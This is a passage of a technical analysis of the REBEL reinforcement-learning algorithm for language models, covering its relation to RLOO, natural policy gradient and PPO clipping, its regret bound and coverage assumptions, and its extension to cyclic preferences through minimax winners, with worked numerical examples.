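−½ (r − r')(d − d') + (1/4η)(d − d')² + a constant

At the start of a batch, d and d' are zero, so only the linear term has a nonzero gradient. The first step therefore matches two-sample RLOO up to a scale factor, which is 4/η for the original loss.

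The quadratic term affects training from the second gradient step on. Averaged over pairs from π_t, it equals 1/(2η) times the variance of the log-ratio. For a small parameter change δ, this is (1/2η)δᵀFδ, the KL penalty in the NPG objective. The loss therefore contains both parts of that objective, and the result depends on how far training minimizes it, from a single gradient step, which gives RLOO, to full minimization of the linearized loss, which gives NPG.

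Plain gradient descent moves gradually between these two points. With an optimizer learning rate of α, k steps cover a fraction 1 − (1 − 4αλ/η²)^k of the NPG update along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ. Convergence is faster in directions to which the policy is more sensitive. The table shows the three-response example with α = 0.1, η = 1 and the loss averaged over all pairs.

| Steps on the batch | A | B | C | Ratio of B to C |
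|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.275 | 0.187 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.618 | 0.224 | 0.158 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 0.723 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.108 | 1.50 |

The early steps distort the ratio of B to C, as plain gradient ascent does, and the later steps repair it.

AdamW divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so a constant factor such as 4/η almost entirely cancels. With identical settings, the first training step would be practically the same for REBEL and two-sample RLOO, whatever the value of η. Because AdamW scales each weight separately, it does not account for the interactions between weights that F represents. It also uses momentum, which spreads a gradient's contribution over the current and later updates, as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*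 explains for NPG. Some of the change in the weights on one batch therefore comes from earlier batches, whose anchors were different.

Other work has arrived at the same combination of a linear reward term and a squared log-ratio. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) splits the gradient of a related squared loss into a part that raises reward and a part that shrinks squared log-ratios. When the samples come from the policy being trained, the second part is aligned with the gradient of a KL penalty. *Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (Wang, 2026) derives a loss of this shape from the χ² divergence, a different measure of distance between distributions. Near the anchor, the χ² and KL divergences have the same quadratic form up to a factor of two, which makes the similarity less surprising. Wang's pseudocode resets the anchor before every update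 and makes one update per batch, so following it literally would mean always evaluating the penalty where its gradient is zero.

### The criticism of PPO's clipping

Gao and colleagues regard PPO as another attempt to make NPG computationally practical, and a poor one. They object that clipping cannot guarantee a small change in the policy and wastes part of each batch. They also argue that PPO lacks NPG's adaptivity, because clipping sets the same permitted range of probability ratios for every response, while a KL penalty lets some ratios change a lot as long as the total divergence stays small.

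For example, if we treat the whole response as the action and set ε to 0.2, clipping stops rewarding an increase in a response's probability from 0.1% once it reaches 0.12%. An increase from 0.1% to 0.2% would produce a KL divergence of only 0.0004. Clipping allows an increase from 50% to 60%, which produces a KL divergence of 0.02, about fifty times as large.

Later work supports part of this criticism. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) examines gradients with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into token probabilities. For tokens with a negative advantage, the gradient of the PPO loss grows as training lowers the token's probability, until clipping sets the gradient to zero. By the paper's formula, the gradient on a token's own logit grows by a factor of 2.2 as the token's probability falls from an initial 90% to 72%, where clipping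 takes effect. The paper also proves that the PPO loss is not convex in the logits.

Its remedy is regression, and one version fits each logit to its old value plus η times the advantage, which is the NPG update for a policy with one parameter per choice. The paper reports more stable training and better results than conventional methods on mathematics, reading comprehension and instruction following. But by default it takes an advantage for every token in the vocabulary from a second model trained with DPO, which is much denser feedback than one reward per response. Also, the REBEL loss isn't generally convex in token logits, because the normalizing terms of later tokens differ between the two responses and so don't cancel. The results therefore support regressing toward the KL-regularized target, but they are only indirect evidence for REBEL.

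Huang and colleagues view clipping more favorably. They analyze a simplified PPO that has both clipping and a KL penalty toward the latest policy. They find that the penalty defines the target and makes it easy to reach, while clipping limits how many samples are needed when probability ratios become large. For rewards between −R and R, the narrowest clipping range guaranteed to leave the target unclipped is exp(−2ηR) to exp(2ηR), which is 0.14 to 7.4 for their choice of η = 1/R. The usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 is wide enough only if η is below about 0.09/R. Gao and colleagues are right that a fixed range is unrelated to the target, but this analysis does not support their description of clipping as an unjustified heuristic.

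### A scalable NPG or a regularized RLOO?

Gao and colleagues compare their update with RLOO and credit Fisher preconditioning with "leading to better performance", but the evidence for this explanation is thin. AdamW does not apply the inverse Fisher matrix, and RLOO can equally use the scaling that AdamW does apply. Any preconditioning must therefore come from repeated steps on the same batch. The summarization runs made four passes with a small learning rate, and it is unknown how much of the NPG step these passes complete. REBEL scored higher than two-sample RLOO on summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, by 78.1% to 74.2%, but the RLOO figure comes from separate runs by Ahmadian and colleagues. In a later experiment, Gao and colleagues set η as high as a million, which leaves the quadratic penalty with almost no influence.

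*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) makes the deflationary case most directly. The paper says that REBEL's derivation largely overlaps with its own, but it deliberately takes only one gradient step on the squared loss, which gives REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline. It also notes a practical drawback of keeping the full pairwise loss. Training software splits a batch into small pieces to balance the load across processors, and REBEL needs both responses to a prompt in the same piece. With the single-step version, each response contributes its own term and can go in any piece.

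Huang and colleagues show that the steps after the first can matter a great deal. They construct a problem with a single prompt for which the starting model already gives the best answer at least one time in six. Even with exact gradients, REINFORCE can need a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε to get within ε of the best reward. The average reward rises throughout, but the best answer first becomes exponentially rare, and its gradient nearly vanishes. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this. Under exact mirror descent, the best answer never becomes less likely, because no response's probability grows by a larger factor in an update than that of the response with the highest reward.

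A version of REBEL that draws both responses from π_t and takes multiple gradient steps per batch provably needs numbers of samples and steps that grow only polynomially in 1/ε. The proof assumes fixed features and a reward that is linear in them. The same kind of guarantee has been proved for PPO without clipping if it has a KL penalty toward the latest policy, so the advantage comes more from the moving anchor than from the squared loss.

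The guarantee also depends on using the anchor. If REBEL took only one plain gradient step per batch, its average update would be REINFORCE's multiplied by 4/η, and with a small enough learning rate the exponential lower bound would apply to it too. In this construction, the difference between fast and exponentially slow learning comes entirely from the later steps on each batch, where the quadratic term is active.

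## The regret bound and sample efficiency in theory

Huang and colleagues' polynomial guarantee for a version of REBEL requires fixed features and a linear reward. Gao and colleagues prove a bound for any kind of network, but they assume each regression succeeds on average. They claim in their abstract that REBEL matches the strongest known guarantees "in terms of convergence and sample complexity".

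### The assumption and the theorem

Assumption 1 limits the REBEL loss ℓ, the squared error in fitting the relative reward, after the update in round t. The average runs over every pair that the sampling procedure could produce and not only over the pairs in the batch:

E[ℓ(θ_{t+1})] ≤ ε

As in the algorithm, y comes from π_t and y' from the base distribution μ. The inequality must hold in all T rounds. It is much weaker than requiring zero error on every pair, because it allows large errors on responses that neither π_t nor μ is likely to produce.

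If the policy does not change in an update, its log-ratios are zero, so its error ε is the average squared relative reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, two responses from π_t and half of all responses correct, that is 0.5. The error is about as large when η is a million, as in one of the Llama 3 experiments, because the log-ratios divided by η are then close to zero.

The second ingredient is the coverage coefficient. For a comparison policy π*, it is the largest density ratio over all prompts and responses:

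C = max π*(y|x) / μ(y|x)

C equals 1 when π* is μ itself, and it is infinite if π* ever writes a response that μ cannot produce.

Theorem 1 then states that at least one of the learned policies, π̂, satisfies the following for every π*:

E_{π*}[r] − E_{π̂}[r] ≤ 2A √(ln|Y| / T) + √(10Cε)

Here |Y| is the number of possible responses and A is a bound on the advantages, which the proof defines. The guarantee is "agnostic", meaning the network need not be able to represent the best possible policy. It applies to the best of the T policies, which may not be the last, so finding that policy would require measuring the policies' rewards.

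### How the proof works

Let Δ(x,y) be the amount by which the scaled log-ratio (1/η) ln π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x) exceeds the true reward r(x,y). Assumption 1 then says that Δ(x,y) − Δ(x,y') has an average square of at most ε. Since y and y' are independent given the prompt, this average splits into three parts, none of which can be negative:

1. the variance of Δ over responses from π_t;
2. the variance of Δ over responses from μ;
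3. the squared difference between the two means of Δ.

Each part is therefore at most ε on average over prompts. Any error shared by all responses to a prompt cancels, as ln Z(x) does.

The next step is to rearrange the definition of Δ:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp( η [ r(x,y) + Δ(x,y) ] )

This is an exact mirror descent update on a slightly wrong reward, r + Δ. Let A_t(x,y) be the wrong reward of a response minus its average under π_t, and let A be the largest absolute value that A_t takes in any round. If η is at most 1/A, each update satisfies

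KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≥ η E_{π*}[A_t] − η²A²

Whenever π* looks better than the current policy by more than ηA², the update brings the policy closer to π*. The KL divergence starts at KL(π*‖π_0) and cannot fall below zero, so this cannot go on for long. Adding up the rounds shows that the average apparent advantage of π* is at most

KL(π*‖π_0)/(ηT) + ηA²

Gao and colleagues assume a uniform initial policy, so the divergence is at most ln|Y|. Setting η to √(ln|Y|/(A²T)) makes the two terms equal and gives the first half of the theorem.

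The second half corrects for the wrong reward. The true and apparent advantages of a response differ by Δ minus its mean under π_t. Gao and colleagues show that the average square of this difference is at most 10ε for responses from μ. Any response is at most C times as likely under π* as under μ, so the average square under π* is at most 10Cε, and the average difference is at most √(10Cε). The factor of 10 is avoidable because the average square under μ equals the sum of the second and third parts in the list above, which is at most ε. The theorem therefore also holds with √(Cε).

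### Why one response comes from the current policy

The third part of the list exists only because the two responses in a pair come from π_t and μ. If both came from a fixed dataset, the regression would provide no information about responses that the policy generates but the dataset lacks.

In the three-response example, training on A and B alone could reach zero loss while the probability of the worthless C rose from 0.2 to 0.9. The same could happen if both responses in each pair came from a dataset with equal numbers of A and B. The comparison policy that always answers A has a coverage coefficient of only 2 on this dataset, so a version of the theorem for such pairs would wrongly guarantee a good result. If one response in each pair comes from π_t instead, a fifth of the pairs contain C. The same rise in C's probability then gives an average squared error of about 3.7, so a successful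 regression will not produce it.

Sampling responses uniformly would also cover both policies. According to Gao and colleagues, Q-NPG (a variant of NPG analyzed in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) does this, which makes the number of samples grow polynomially with the number of actions. That would be infeasible for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^249 responses of 53 tokens. REBEL avoids the problem because it can return to the same prompt and draw one response from each distribution.

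Gao and colleagues add that y may come from a different distribution ν_t if the bound includes the largest ratio π_t/ν_t as an extra factor. For y, they suggest the worst of N samples from π_t, paired with the best of N. This distribution covers π_t, as they say, but the ratio can be very large. If the single best response has a probability of 1% under π_t, it is the worst of five only when all five samples are that response, so the ratio is 100 million. The theorem therefore gives little support to their experiments with these pairs.

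### Iterations

Theorem 1 bounds only the number of iterations, which is one meaning of "sample efficiency". The term can also refer to the number of samples in each iteration, or to the number of reward queries a real training run needs to reach a given quality.

For the 53-token summaries and a vocabulary of 50,000, ln|Y| is 53 × ln 50,000, or about 573. If A is 1, the first term of the bound falls to 0.1 after about 229,000 iterations.

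This figure is too pessimistic, because training starts from a fine-tuned model rather than a uniform distribution. The proof uses the uniform start only to replace KL(π*‖π_0) with ln|Y|, so we can keep the KL term instead. After training, the REBEL policies had a KL divergence of 29.0 from the starting model at 2.8 billion parameters and 32.6 at 1.4 billion. For a comparison policy with a divergence of 30, about 12,000 iterations suffice.

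The actual runs were far shorter. One pass over 117,000 prompts in batches of 512 takes about 229 iterations. For a distance of 30, the first term is then still 0.72 even with the best step size, which is about 0.36. The runs used a step size of 1. With η and A both equal to 1, the term ηA² alone is 1, regardless of the number of iterations.

With exact regression, the policy would converge much faster. Repeated exact updates with a fixed reward leave a gap of at most KL(π*‖π_0)/(ηT), so with η = 1 and a KL divergence of 30, the gap is at most 0.1 after 300 iterations. The slower 1/√T rate arises because the proof treats the wrong reward r + Δ as arbitrary in each round. Errors may point in opposite directions from one round to the next, and only small steps protect against that. The iteration count also depends on how much each regression changes the policy, since a single exact update with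 η = 300 would give the same bound.

The constant A can be large even when Assumption 1 holds, because A includes Δ and is a maximum over all responses, while Assumption 1 limits only an average. Suppose that π_t generates a certain response once in a million samples, and that Δ is 100 for this response and zero for all others. With both responses drawn from π_t, this adds only 0.02 to the average squared error, but it raises A to about 100 and makes the required number of iterations 10,000 times as large. The proof can be tightened somewhat, because the inequality it relies on also holds when A_t is very negative. Only large upward errors, where the policy raised a response's probability far more than the reward justified, cause the problem, but Assumption 1 does not rule them out.

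### Coverage

The coverage coefficient can be far larger than any of these numbers, since the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If π* gives each token of a 53-token summary 1.5 times the probability that μ gives it, the ratio for the whole summary is about 2 billion. With 1,000 tokens, even a factor of 1.1 per token makes the ratio larger than 10^41.

If μ is the starting model, C is at least the exponential of the KL divergence, because the divergence is an average log-ratio and C is the largest ratio. A comparison policy with a divergence of 30 therefore has a C of at least e^30, or about 10^13. The estimate of 12,000 iterations thus also requires almost perfect regression. The table gives the values at which each term of the bound equals 0.1, with A = 1 and the starting model as μ.

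| Comparison policy | KL from the start | Iterations | C | Largest permitted ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed response of 53 tokens, uniform start | 573 | 229,000 | 10^249 | 10^−252 |
| A policy as far from the start as the trained ones | 30 | 12,000 | at least 10^13 | 10^−16 |
| The starting model restricted to its correct answers, if 10% are correct | 2.3 | 920 | 10 | 10^−4 |

The last row applies to tasks with an automatic check. If the starting model solves a problem with probability p, the policy that samples from the model's correct answers earns the full reward and has a coverage coefficient of 1/p, regardless of answer length. But the hardest prompt determines C, so one problem the model never solves makes it infinite.

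The guarantee also depends on the choice of μ. If μ is a dataset of good responses, the policy that generated the dataset has C = 1, and the theorem implies that the trained model will be about as good as that policy if the regressions succeed, which is useful for hybrid training. When μ is π_t, as in the summarization experiments, only the current policy has C = 1, and comparison with it is trivial. Coverage of any better policy has to come from the model's own responses, and it changes from round to round.

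C describes the worst case, in which the regression errors fall exactly on the responses that π* prefers. A network that shares features across responses may generalize much better. Gao and colleagues write that the proof extends easily to finer measures that account for the functions the network can represent. They also prove a bound of the same form for preferences that form cycles, under a stronger coverage condition.

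### Samples per iteration and reward queries

The number of samples per iteration enters the theorem only through ε. Gao and colleagues consider a small ε plausible because transformers are flexible enough to fit reward differences. They work out how ε depends on the amount of data in one case, the earlier one with fixed features and a reward linear in them, where each round is an ordinary linear regression. With d features and n pairs, the error typically scales as d/n. They expect a similar dependence on an effective dimension for very wide networks.

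The rate d/n is standard for noisy rewards. If the reward is an exact function of the response, as with a fixed reward model, then d pairs with linearly independent feature differences determine the weights, and the error drops to zero.

When rewards are noisy, with 1,000 features and an error of exactly d/n, the last row of the table requires 10 million pairs per iteration for an ε of 10^−4, or about 9 billion pairs over 920 iterations. The summarization runs used 117,000 pairs. Halving the target gap quadruples both the iterations and the pairs per iteration, so the total grows sixteenfold.

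Much of this total is unnecessary, because the reward function does not change but the calculation includes new pairs to learn it again in every round. An algorithm could keep the old pairs, or fit a reward estimate once and query that instead. Only experiments can show how many reward queries a real run needs with AdamW, four passes per batch and a pretrained network, since the theorem does not cover this.

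### The older guarantees

Gao and colleagues describe their bound as the strongest type of agnostic result known in reinforcement learning. They compare it with results for NPG, policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP), and conservative policy iteration (CPI), which changes the policy by a small amount in each round.

Agarwal and colleagues present the bounds for CPI and NPG side by side, and list PSDP as related to CPI. Each bound has a term that shrinks as 1/√T and an error term that involves a density ratio to the optimal policy. They do not consider sample complexity directly, noting that it is part of the error terms. REBEL's bound has the same structure, so the claim of a match is fair for convergence, but REBEL also leaves the sample complexity unspecified.

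The match is also not exact, because the NPG analysis separates two sources of error that C multiplies together in Theorem 1. In the NPG bound, the density ratio multiplies only the approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data because the model cannot represent the target. A condition number multiplies the statistical error from limited data, and a suitable starting distribution can keep that number proportional to the number of features. The NPG bound can therefore be much better when the model can represent the target and the only error comes from limited data.

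REBEL and NPG share a practical advantage over CPI and PSDP. CPI and PSDP add a new policy to a collection in every round, so the final policy grows with the number of iterations, while REBEL always ends with one network. Agarwal and colleagues think this growth is probably why people use CPI and PSDP less.

### Sample complexity with a KL-regularized objective

Later work directly counts the reward queries needed for a different goal, which is to bring a policy's KL-regularized objective, defined with a fixed reference model, within a given gap of the optimum. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that this number is of order η/gap for small gaps, whereas earlier analyses had given 1/gap². Both rates omit a factor for the complexity of the reward functions, and a lower bound confirms the new rate.

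The improvement comes from the curvature of the objective. A policy's shortfall from the optimum is exactly its KL divergence from the optimal policy, divided by η. If the policy is optimal for an estimated reward, the shortfall is approximately η/2 times the variance of the estimation error. The squared error of a regression falls as 1/n, so the shortfall does too. The older analyses bounded the shortfall by the average size of the error, which falls only as 1/√n.

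Their algorithm first samples responses from the reference model, fits a rough reward function and computes the optimal policy for that reward. It then samples from this new policy and refits the reward function on all the data. It needs on the order of η²D² + η/gap samples, where D² measures how well the reference model's responses determine the reward of any other response. With η = 20, D² = 100 and a gap of 0.001, the sum is 60,000. If D² multiplied the second term instead, as it does in the corresponding bound for data from the reference model alone, the figure would be 2 million. Both figures omit constants and logarithms. This result supports REBEL's practice of sampling from an improved policy, and one intermediate policy is enough.

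Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that with a fixed dataset, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. Their algorithm, unlike REBEL, lowers its reward estimates where data are scarce, and it reaches the 1/gap rate when the data cover only the optimal policy.

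Coverage is easier to achieve for this objective. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(ηr)/Z(x), so with rewards between 0 and 1 its coverage coefficient is at most e^η, regardless of response length. This bound is about 2.7 for η = 1 but about 485 million for η = 20.

The theory is nearly complete for the simplest case, in which a table stores the reward of every prompt and response. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed dataset of n samples. Let M be the number of prompts times the number of responses times the coverage coefficient. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable gap is of order ηM/n when η is below √(n/M), but returns to the slow rate of √(M/n) when η is above that threshold and the penalty is therefore light.

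The same limitation applies if the goal is to maximize expected reward, as in Theorem 1. The optimum of the regularized objective can fall short of a comparison policy by as much as that policy's KL divergence from the reference, divided by η. To keep this shortfall below the target gap, η has to be about KL/gap, so η/gap becomes KL/gap². The faster rate therefore reflects an easier objective and does not mean that maximizing reward takes fewer samples.

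The 2024 analysis also differs from Theorem 1 in assuming an oracle that computes the optimal policy for any estimated reward without using any samples. REBEL's regressions are meant to approximate that computation. The newer bounds therefore count reward queries, while Theorem 1 counts optimization rounds and assumes that each round has enough data.

In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize REBEL's assumptions about optimization. They argue that methods which improve the current policy step by step need a strong condition called policy completeness, which roughly means that the network can represent the improved version of every policy it passes through. Assumption 1 contains a condition of this kind, because ε can be small only if the network can approximate the mirror descent update from each π_t. This is automatic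 with fixed features and a linear reward, since the update just adds a multiple of the reward's weights to θ, but it is an open question for a transformer.

Their alternative, from several of REBEL's developers, regresses toward the fixed optimal policy in every round. They report polynomial sample complexity without special exploration, provided the starting model's chance of solving each problem stays above some positive minimum. The same condition keeps C finite in the last row of the table.

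## Extension to preferences that form cycles

REBEL as described so far needs a reward function that gives every response a number, but human preferences cannot always be represented this way. If most people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, the preferences form a cycle and there is no top response to train toward. Gao and colleagues extend REBEL to this case by replacing the fixed reward with a response's average score against responses from the current policy.

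### Why no reward fits a cycle

Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 0.8. A reward that reproduced these majorities would need r(a) > r(b), r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of the three comparisons are differences of rewards that must add up to zero, but here each is ln 4, or about 1.39.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. If a third of the members rank three responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b, then two-thirds prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider transitivity unlikely when preferences are pooled across a population of raters.

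One person's preferences can also form a cycle if that person judges different pairs on different features. The example with probabilities of 0.8 requires some people like this. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so if everyone had one, the three probabilities would add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.4.

A Bradley–Terry model trained on cyclic data still produces rewards, but they depend on how often each pair appears in the data. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all responses the same reward. If both responses in each pair are instead drawn independently from a policy that answers a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best fit gives c a reward 0.12 higher than a's and 0.61 higher than b's. The fitted model then gives c a 65% chance of beating b, although b actually beats c 80% of the time. Maximizing this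 reward leads to a policy that always answers c.

A cycle in preferences doesn't matter if one response still wins a majority against every other. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a cycle must exist when there is no such winner, but can also exist when there is one. For example, three poor answers may beat each other in a circle while a fourth beats them all.

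A reward model can also fail to rank the majority winner first when preferences form no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that standard training from human feedback favors the response with the highest average win rate. If a beats both b and c 51% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, a is the majority winner. But b's average win rate is 69.5% and a's is 51%, so a reward model fitted to equal numbers of each pair ranks b first. It is debatable whether this ranking is a mistake, since b nearly ties with a and does far better than a against c.

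### The minimax winner

Gao and colleagues assume access to a preference model that gives the probability P that one response beats another, and they rescale it:

l(x,y,y') = 2P(y beats y' | x) − 1

This score ranges from −1 to 1. It is zero when the two responses are evenly matched, and swapping them changes its sign. For two policies π and π', l(π,π') is the average score when responses from π are compared with responses from π'.

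The score defines a game in which two players each choose a policy. One receives l(π,π') and the other receives its negative. The game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage. The minimax winner is a policy π_MW for which l(π_MW,π) is at least zero for every π, so no other policy beats it more than half the time on average. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues take the concept of a minimax winner from social choice theory and note that one always exists if policies can randomize.

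In the example, the minimax winner assigns each response a probability of one third. Any response then scores 0.6 against one third of its opponents, −0.6 against another third and 0 against itself, so its average score is zero. If one response wins a majority against every other, the minimax winner always chooses that response. When a reward function explains the preferences, the minimax winner therefore matches the policy that maximizes that reward.

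The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this ideal:

DG(π) = max_{π'} l(π',π) − min_{π'} l(π,π')

By symmetry, this gap is twice the score of the policy's best opponent. For the policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best opponent always answers c. It scores 0.12, so it wins 56% of the time and the gap is 0.24.

Swamy and colleagues argue that randomizing avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy, which is true when preferences form a strong cycle. The game does not protect minorities in general, however. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the minimax winner always gives that response. One of their objections to reward models is that when people are evenly split between two options, a slight error in the learned reward leads the policy to abandon one of them. A slight error in a learned preference model would have the same result.

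### Self-play with one policy

The usual way to solve such a game is to train two policies against each other with a no-regret algorithm. An algorithm has no regret if its total reward over T rounds falls short of the best fixed policy's total by an amount Reg(T) that grows more slowly than T. Mirror descent has this property with a suitable step size. But training two large models this way takes more memory than training one, and adversarial training tends to be unstable.

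Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. If both players start from the same policy and use the same algorithm, they receive the same rewards and remain identical, so one can train a single copy. In round t, the reward of a response is its average score against the current policy:

r_t(x,y) = E_{y''∼π_t}[l(x,y,y'')]

Let π̄ be the uniform mixture of the T policies, which picks one of them at random to write each response. For any opponent π, l(π,π̄) is the average of l(π,π_t) over the rounds. Since a policy scores zero against itself, this average is also how much π would have outperformed the algorithm per round. It is therefore at most Reg(T)/T, and the duality gap of the mixture is at most 2Reg(T)/T.

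The reward can represent a cycle because it changes from round to round. A response loses value when the responses that beat it become common. Swamy and colleagues compare the process to repeatedly updating a reward model, and suggest that ordinary reward-based training could find the minimax winner on average if it refitted the reward model often enough on fresh samples. In the example, the Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairs from the current policy ranks the responses in the same order as r_t, but it becomes misleading if training keeps using it after the policy has changed.

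### REBEL with a third response

To use this reward, Gao and colleagues add a third response y'' as a common opponent. The loss becomes

ℓ(θ) = ( (1/η) [ ln π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − ln π_θ(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x) ] − [ l(x,y,y'') − l(x,y',y'') ] )²

Here y and y'' come from π_t, and y' comes from the base distribution μ. The opponent y'' appears only in the target, so its log-probability under the policy is not needed.

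For a fixed pair y and y', the loss averaged over opponents equals the squared distance between the scaled difference of log-ratios and the average target, plus the variance of the target, which does not depend on θ. Minimizing the loss therefore fits the scaled difference to the average target, r_t(x,y) − r_t(x,y'), even though no single comparison gives that average.

The target can be noisy. When the current policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the target for the pair a and b is 0.6 if the opponent is a or b and −1.2 if the opponent is c. Its mean is 0.24, but its standard deviation is 0.72. Averaging over nine opponents would reduce the standard deviation to 0.24, but would require more generated responses and more calls to the preference model.

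If μ is π_t, the third response is unnecessary. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a closely related loss, that replacing the difference of average scores with the result of comparing y with y' directly does not change the minimizer. In the example, the direct scores are 0.6 for a over b, b over c, and c over a, and no policy can fit all three at once. The least-squares fit, with each pair weighted by how often π_t produces it, has gaps of 0.24, −0.30 and 0.06, which are exactly the differences in r_t. With another μ, the weights change and the equality fails, so hybrid training still needs the third response.

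Several related algorithms obtain their targets differently. Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, combines IPO's constant target with a reference-policy term, while online IPO measures log-ratios only relative to the reference policy. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) fits log-ratios to estimated win rates, and Direct Nash Optimization also requires an estimated win rate for each response.

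### An error in the binary-feedback formula

Gao and colleagues also cover the case where one observes only who won. They write o_{y,y'} for a result that is 1 if y beats y' and 0 otherwise, and they replace the target with o_{y,y'} − o_{y',y''}. This formula appears to contain two slips. Both responses should face the same opponent, so the first term should be o_{y,y''}. A factor of two is also missing, because the average of o is P, and a difference in P is half the corresponding difference in l. The target should be

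2 (o_{y,y''} − o_{y',y''})

The missing factor probably comes from a sentence that gives the average of o as l. That can't be right, because o is always zero or one, while l can be negative. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Gao and colleagues correctly give the average as P.

The missing factor only halves the effective step size. The wrong index can cause a larger error, depending on μ. If both y and y' come from π_t, the errors average out and the printed formula gives an update in the right direction with three quarters of the intended step size. But if μ always returns b, the printed target for the pair c and b averages −0.21, so c becomes less likely relative to b. The correct target is positive, 0.30, because c has the highest reward of the three responses and b has the lowest.

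### One round and twenty rounds

With the policy at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rewards are

- r(a) = 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06
- r(b) = 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.18
- r(c) = 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.12

The rarest response has the highest reward because it beats the most common one. With η = 1, an exact update multiplies the three probabilities by 1.062, 0.835 and 1.127. Dividing the results by their sum, 1.007, gives new probabilities of about 0.527, 0.249 and 0.224.

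The table shows the results of continuing the exact updates. The KL column contains KL(π_MW‖π_t), except in the last row, where the average policy replaces π_t.

| Round | a | b | c | KL | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.527 | 0.249 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.145 | 0.457 | 0.114 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.320 | 0.557 | 0.175 | 0.52 |
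| 15 | 0.153 | 0.687 | 0.160 | 0.264 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.612 | 0.328 | 0.060 | 0.376 | 0.34 |
| Average of rounds 0 to 20 | 0.312 | 0.370 | 0.317 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

The policy first favors a, then c (which beats a), then b (which beats c), and then a again. A full circle takes about 21 rounds, and the circles widen. But the average of the policies already gives a, b and c a probability of close to one third each.

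To see why the policy never settles, consider how an exact update changes its distance from the minimax winner:

KL(π_MW‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π_MW‖π_t) − η l(π_MW,π_t) + ln Z_t

With an ordinary reward, the middle term moves the policy toward the best one, as in the proof of Theorem 1. In this game the minimax winner scores zero against every policy, so that term is zero. Only ln Z_t remains, the logarithm of the average of exp(ηr_t) under π_t. Since r_t averages zero, ln Z_t cannot be negative, and here it is positive in every round. A smaller step size slows the drift, roughly in proportion to η², but never reverses it.

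The average policy behaves better because good scores accumulate. Adding up the T updates gives

l(y,π̄) = [ ln π_T(y)/π_0(y) + Σ_t ln Z_t ] / (ηT)

A probability cannot exceed 1, and ln Z_t is at most η²/2 for rewards between −1 and 1. Therefore, no response y can beat the average policy by more than ln(1/π_0(y))/(ηT) + η/2. If η is proportional to 1/√T, this bound goes to zero as T grows. The policy that gives each response probability one third is the only one that no response beats, so the average policy must converge to it.

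Swamy and colleagues observed similar behavior in a simulated walking robot. The preference between two runs depended on where the robot finished, and each direction lost to the directions just ahead of it. During training, the robot's final position moved around in full circles. Only the average over training matches a minimax winner that spreads its finishing points around the circle. In a smaller test with three options and cyclic preferences, self-play found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a reward-model approach typically chose a single option. Swamy and colleagues did not test language models.

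### Theorem 2

Theorem 2 extends the regret bound to this setting. It assumes that the average squared error in fitting r_t(x,y) − r_t(x,y') is at most ε in every round. The uniform mixture π̂ of all the policies then satisfies

DG(π̂) ≤ 4A √(ln|Y| / T) + 2√(10 C_μ ε)

The proof is the same as that of Theorem 1, except that the reward changes each round. Both terms are twice as large as before because the duality gap includes the best opponent's score twice.

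Theorem 2 gives a weaker guarantee than Theorem 1 because it covers only the mixture of the learned policies, not the best of them. In the table, every later policy is farther from the minimax winner in KL divergence than the first. Using the mixture requires storing every past model, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* calls prohibitive for large language models. Averaging the networks' weights cannot replace the mixture because it does not average their probabilities.

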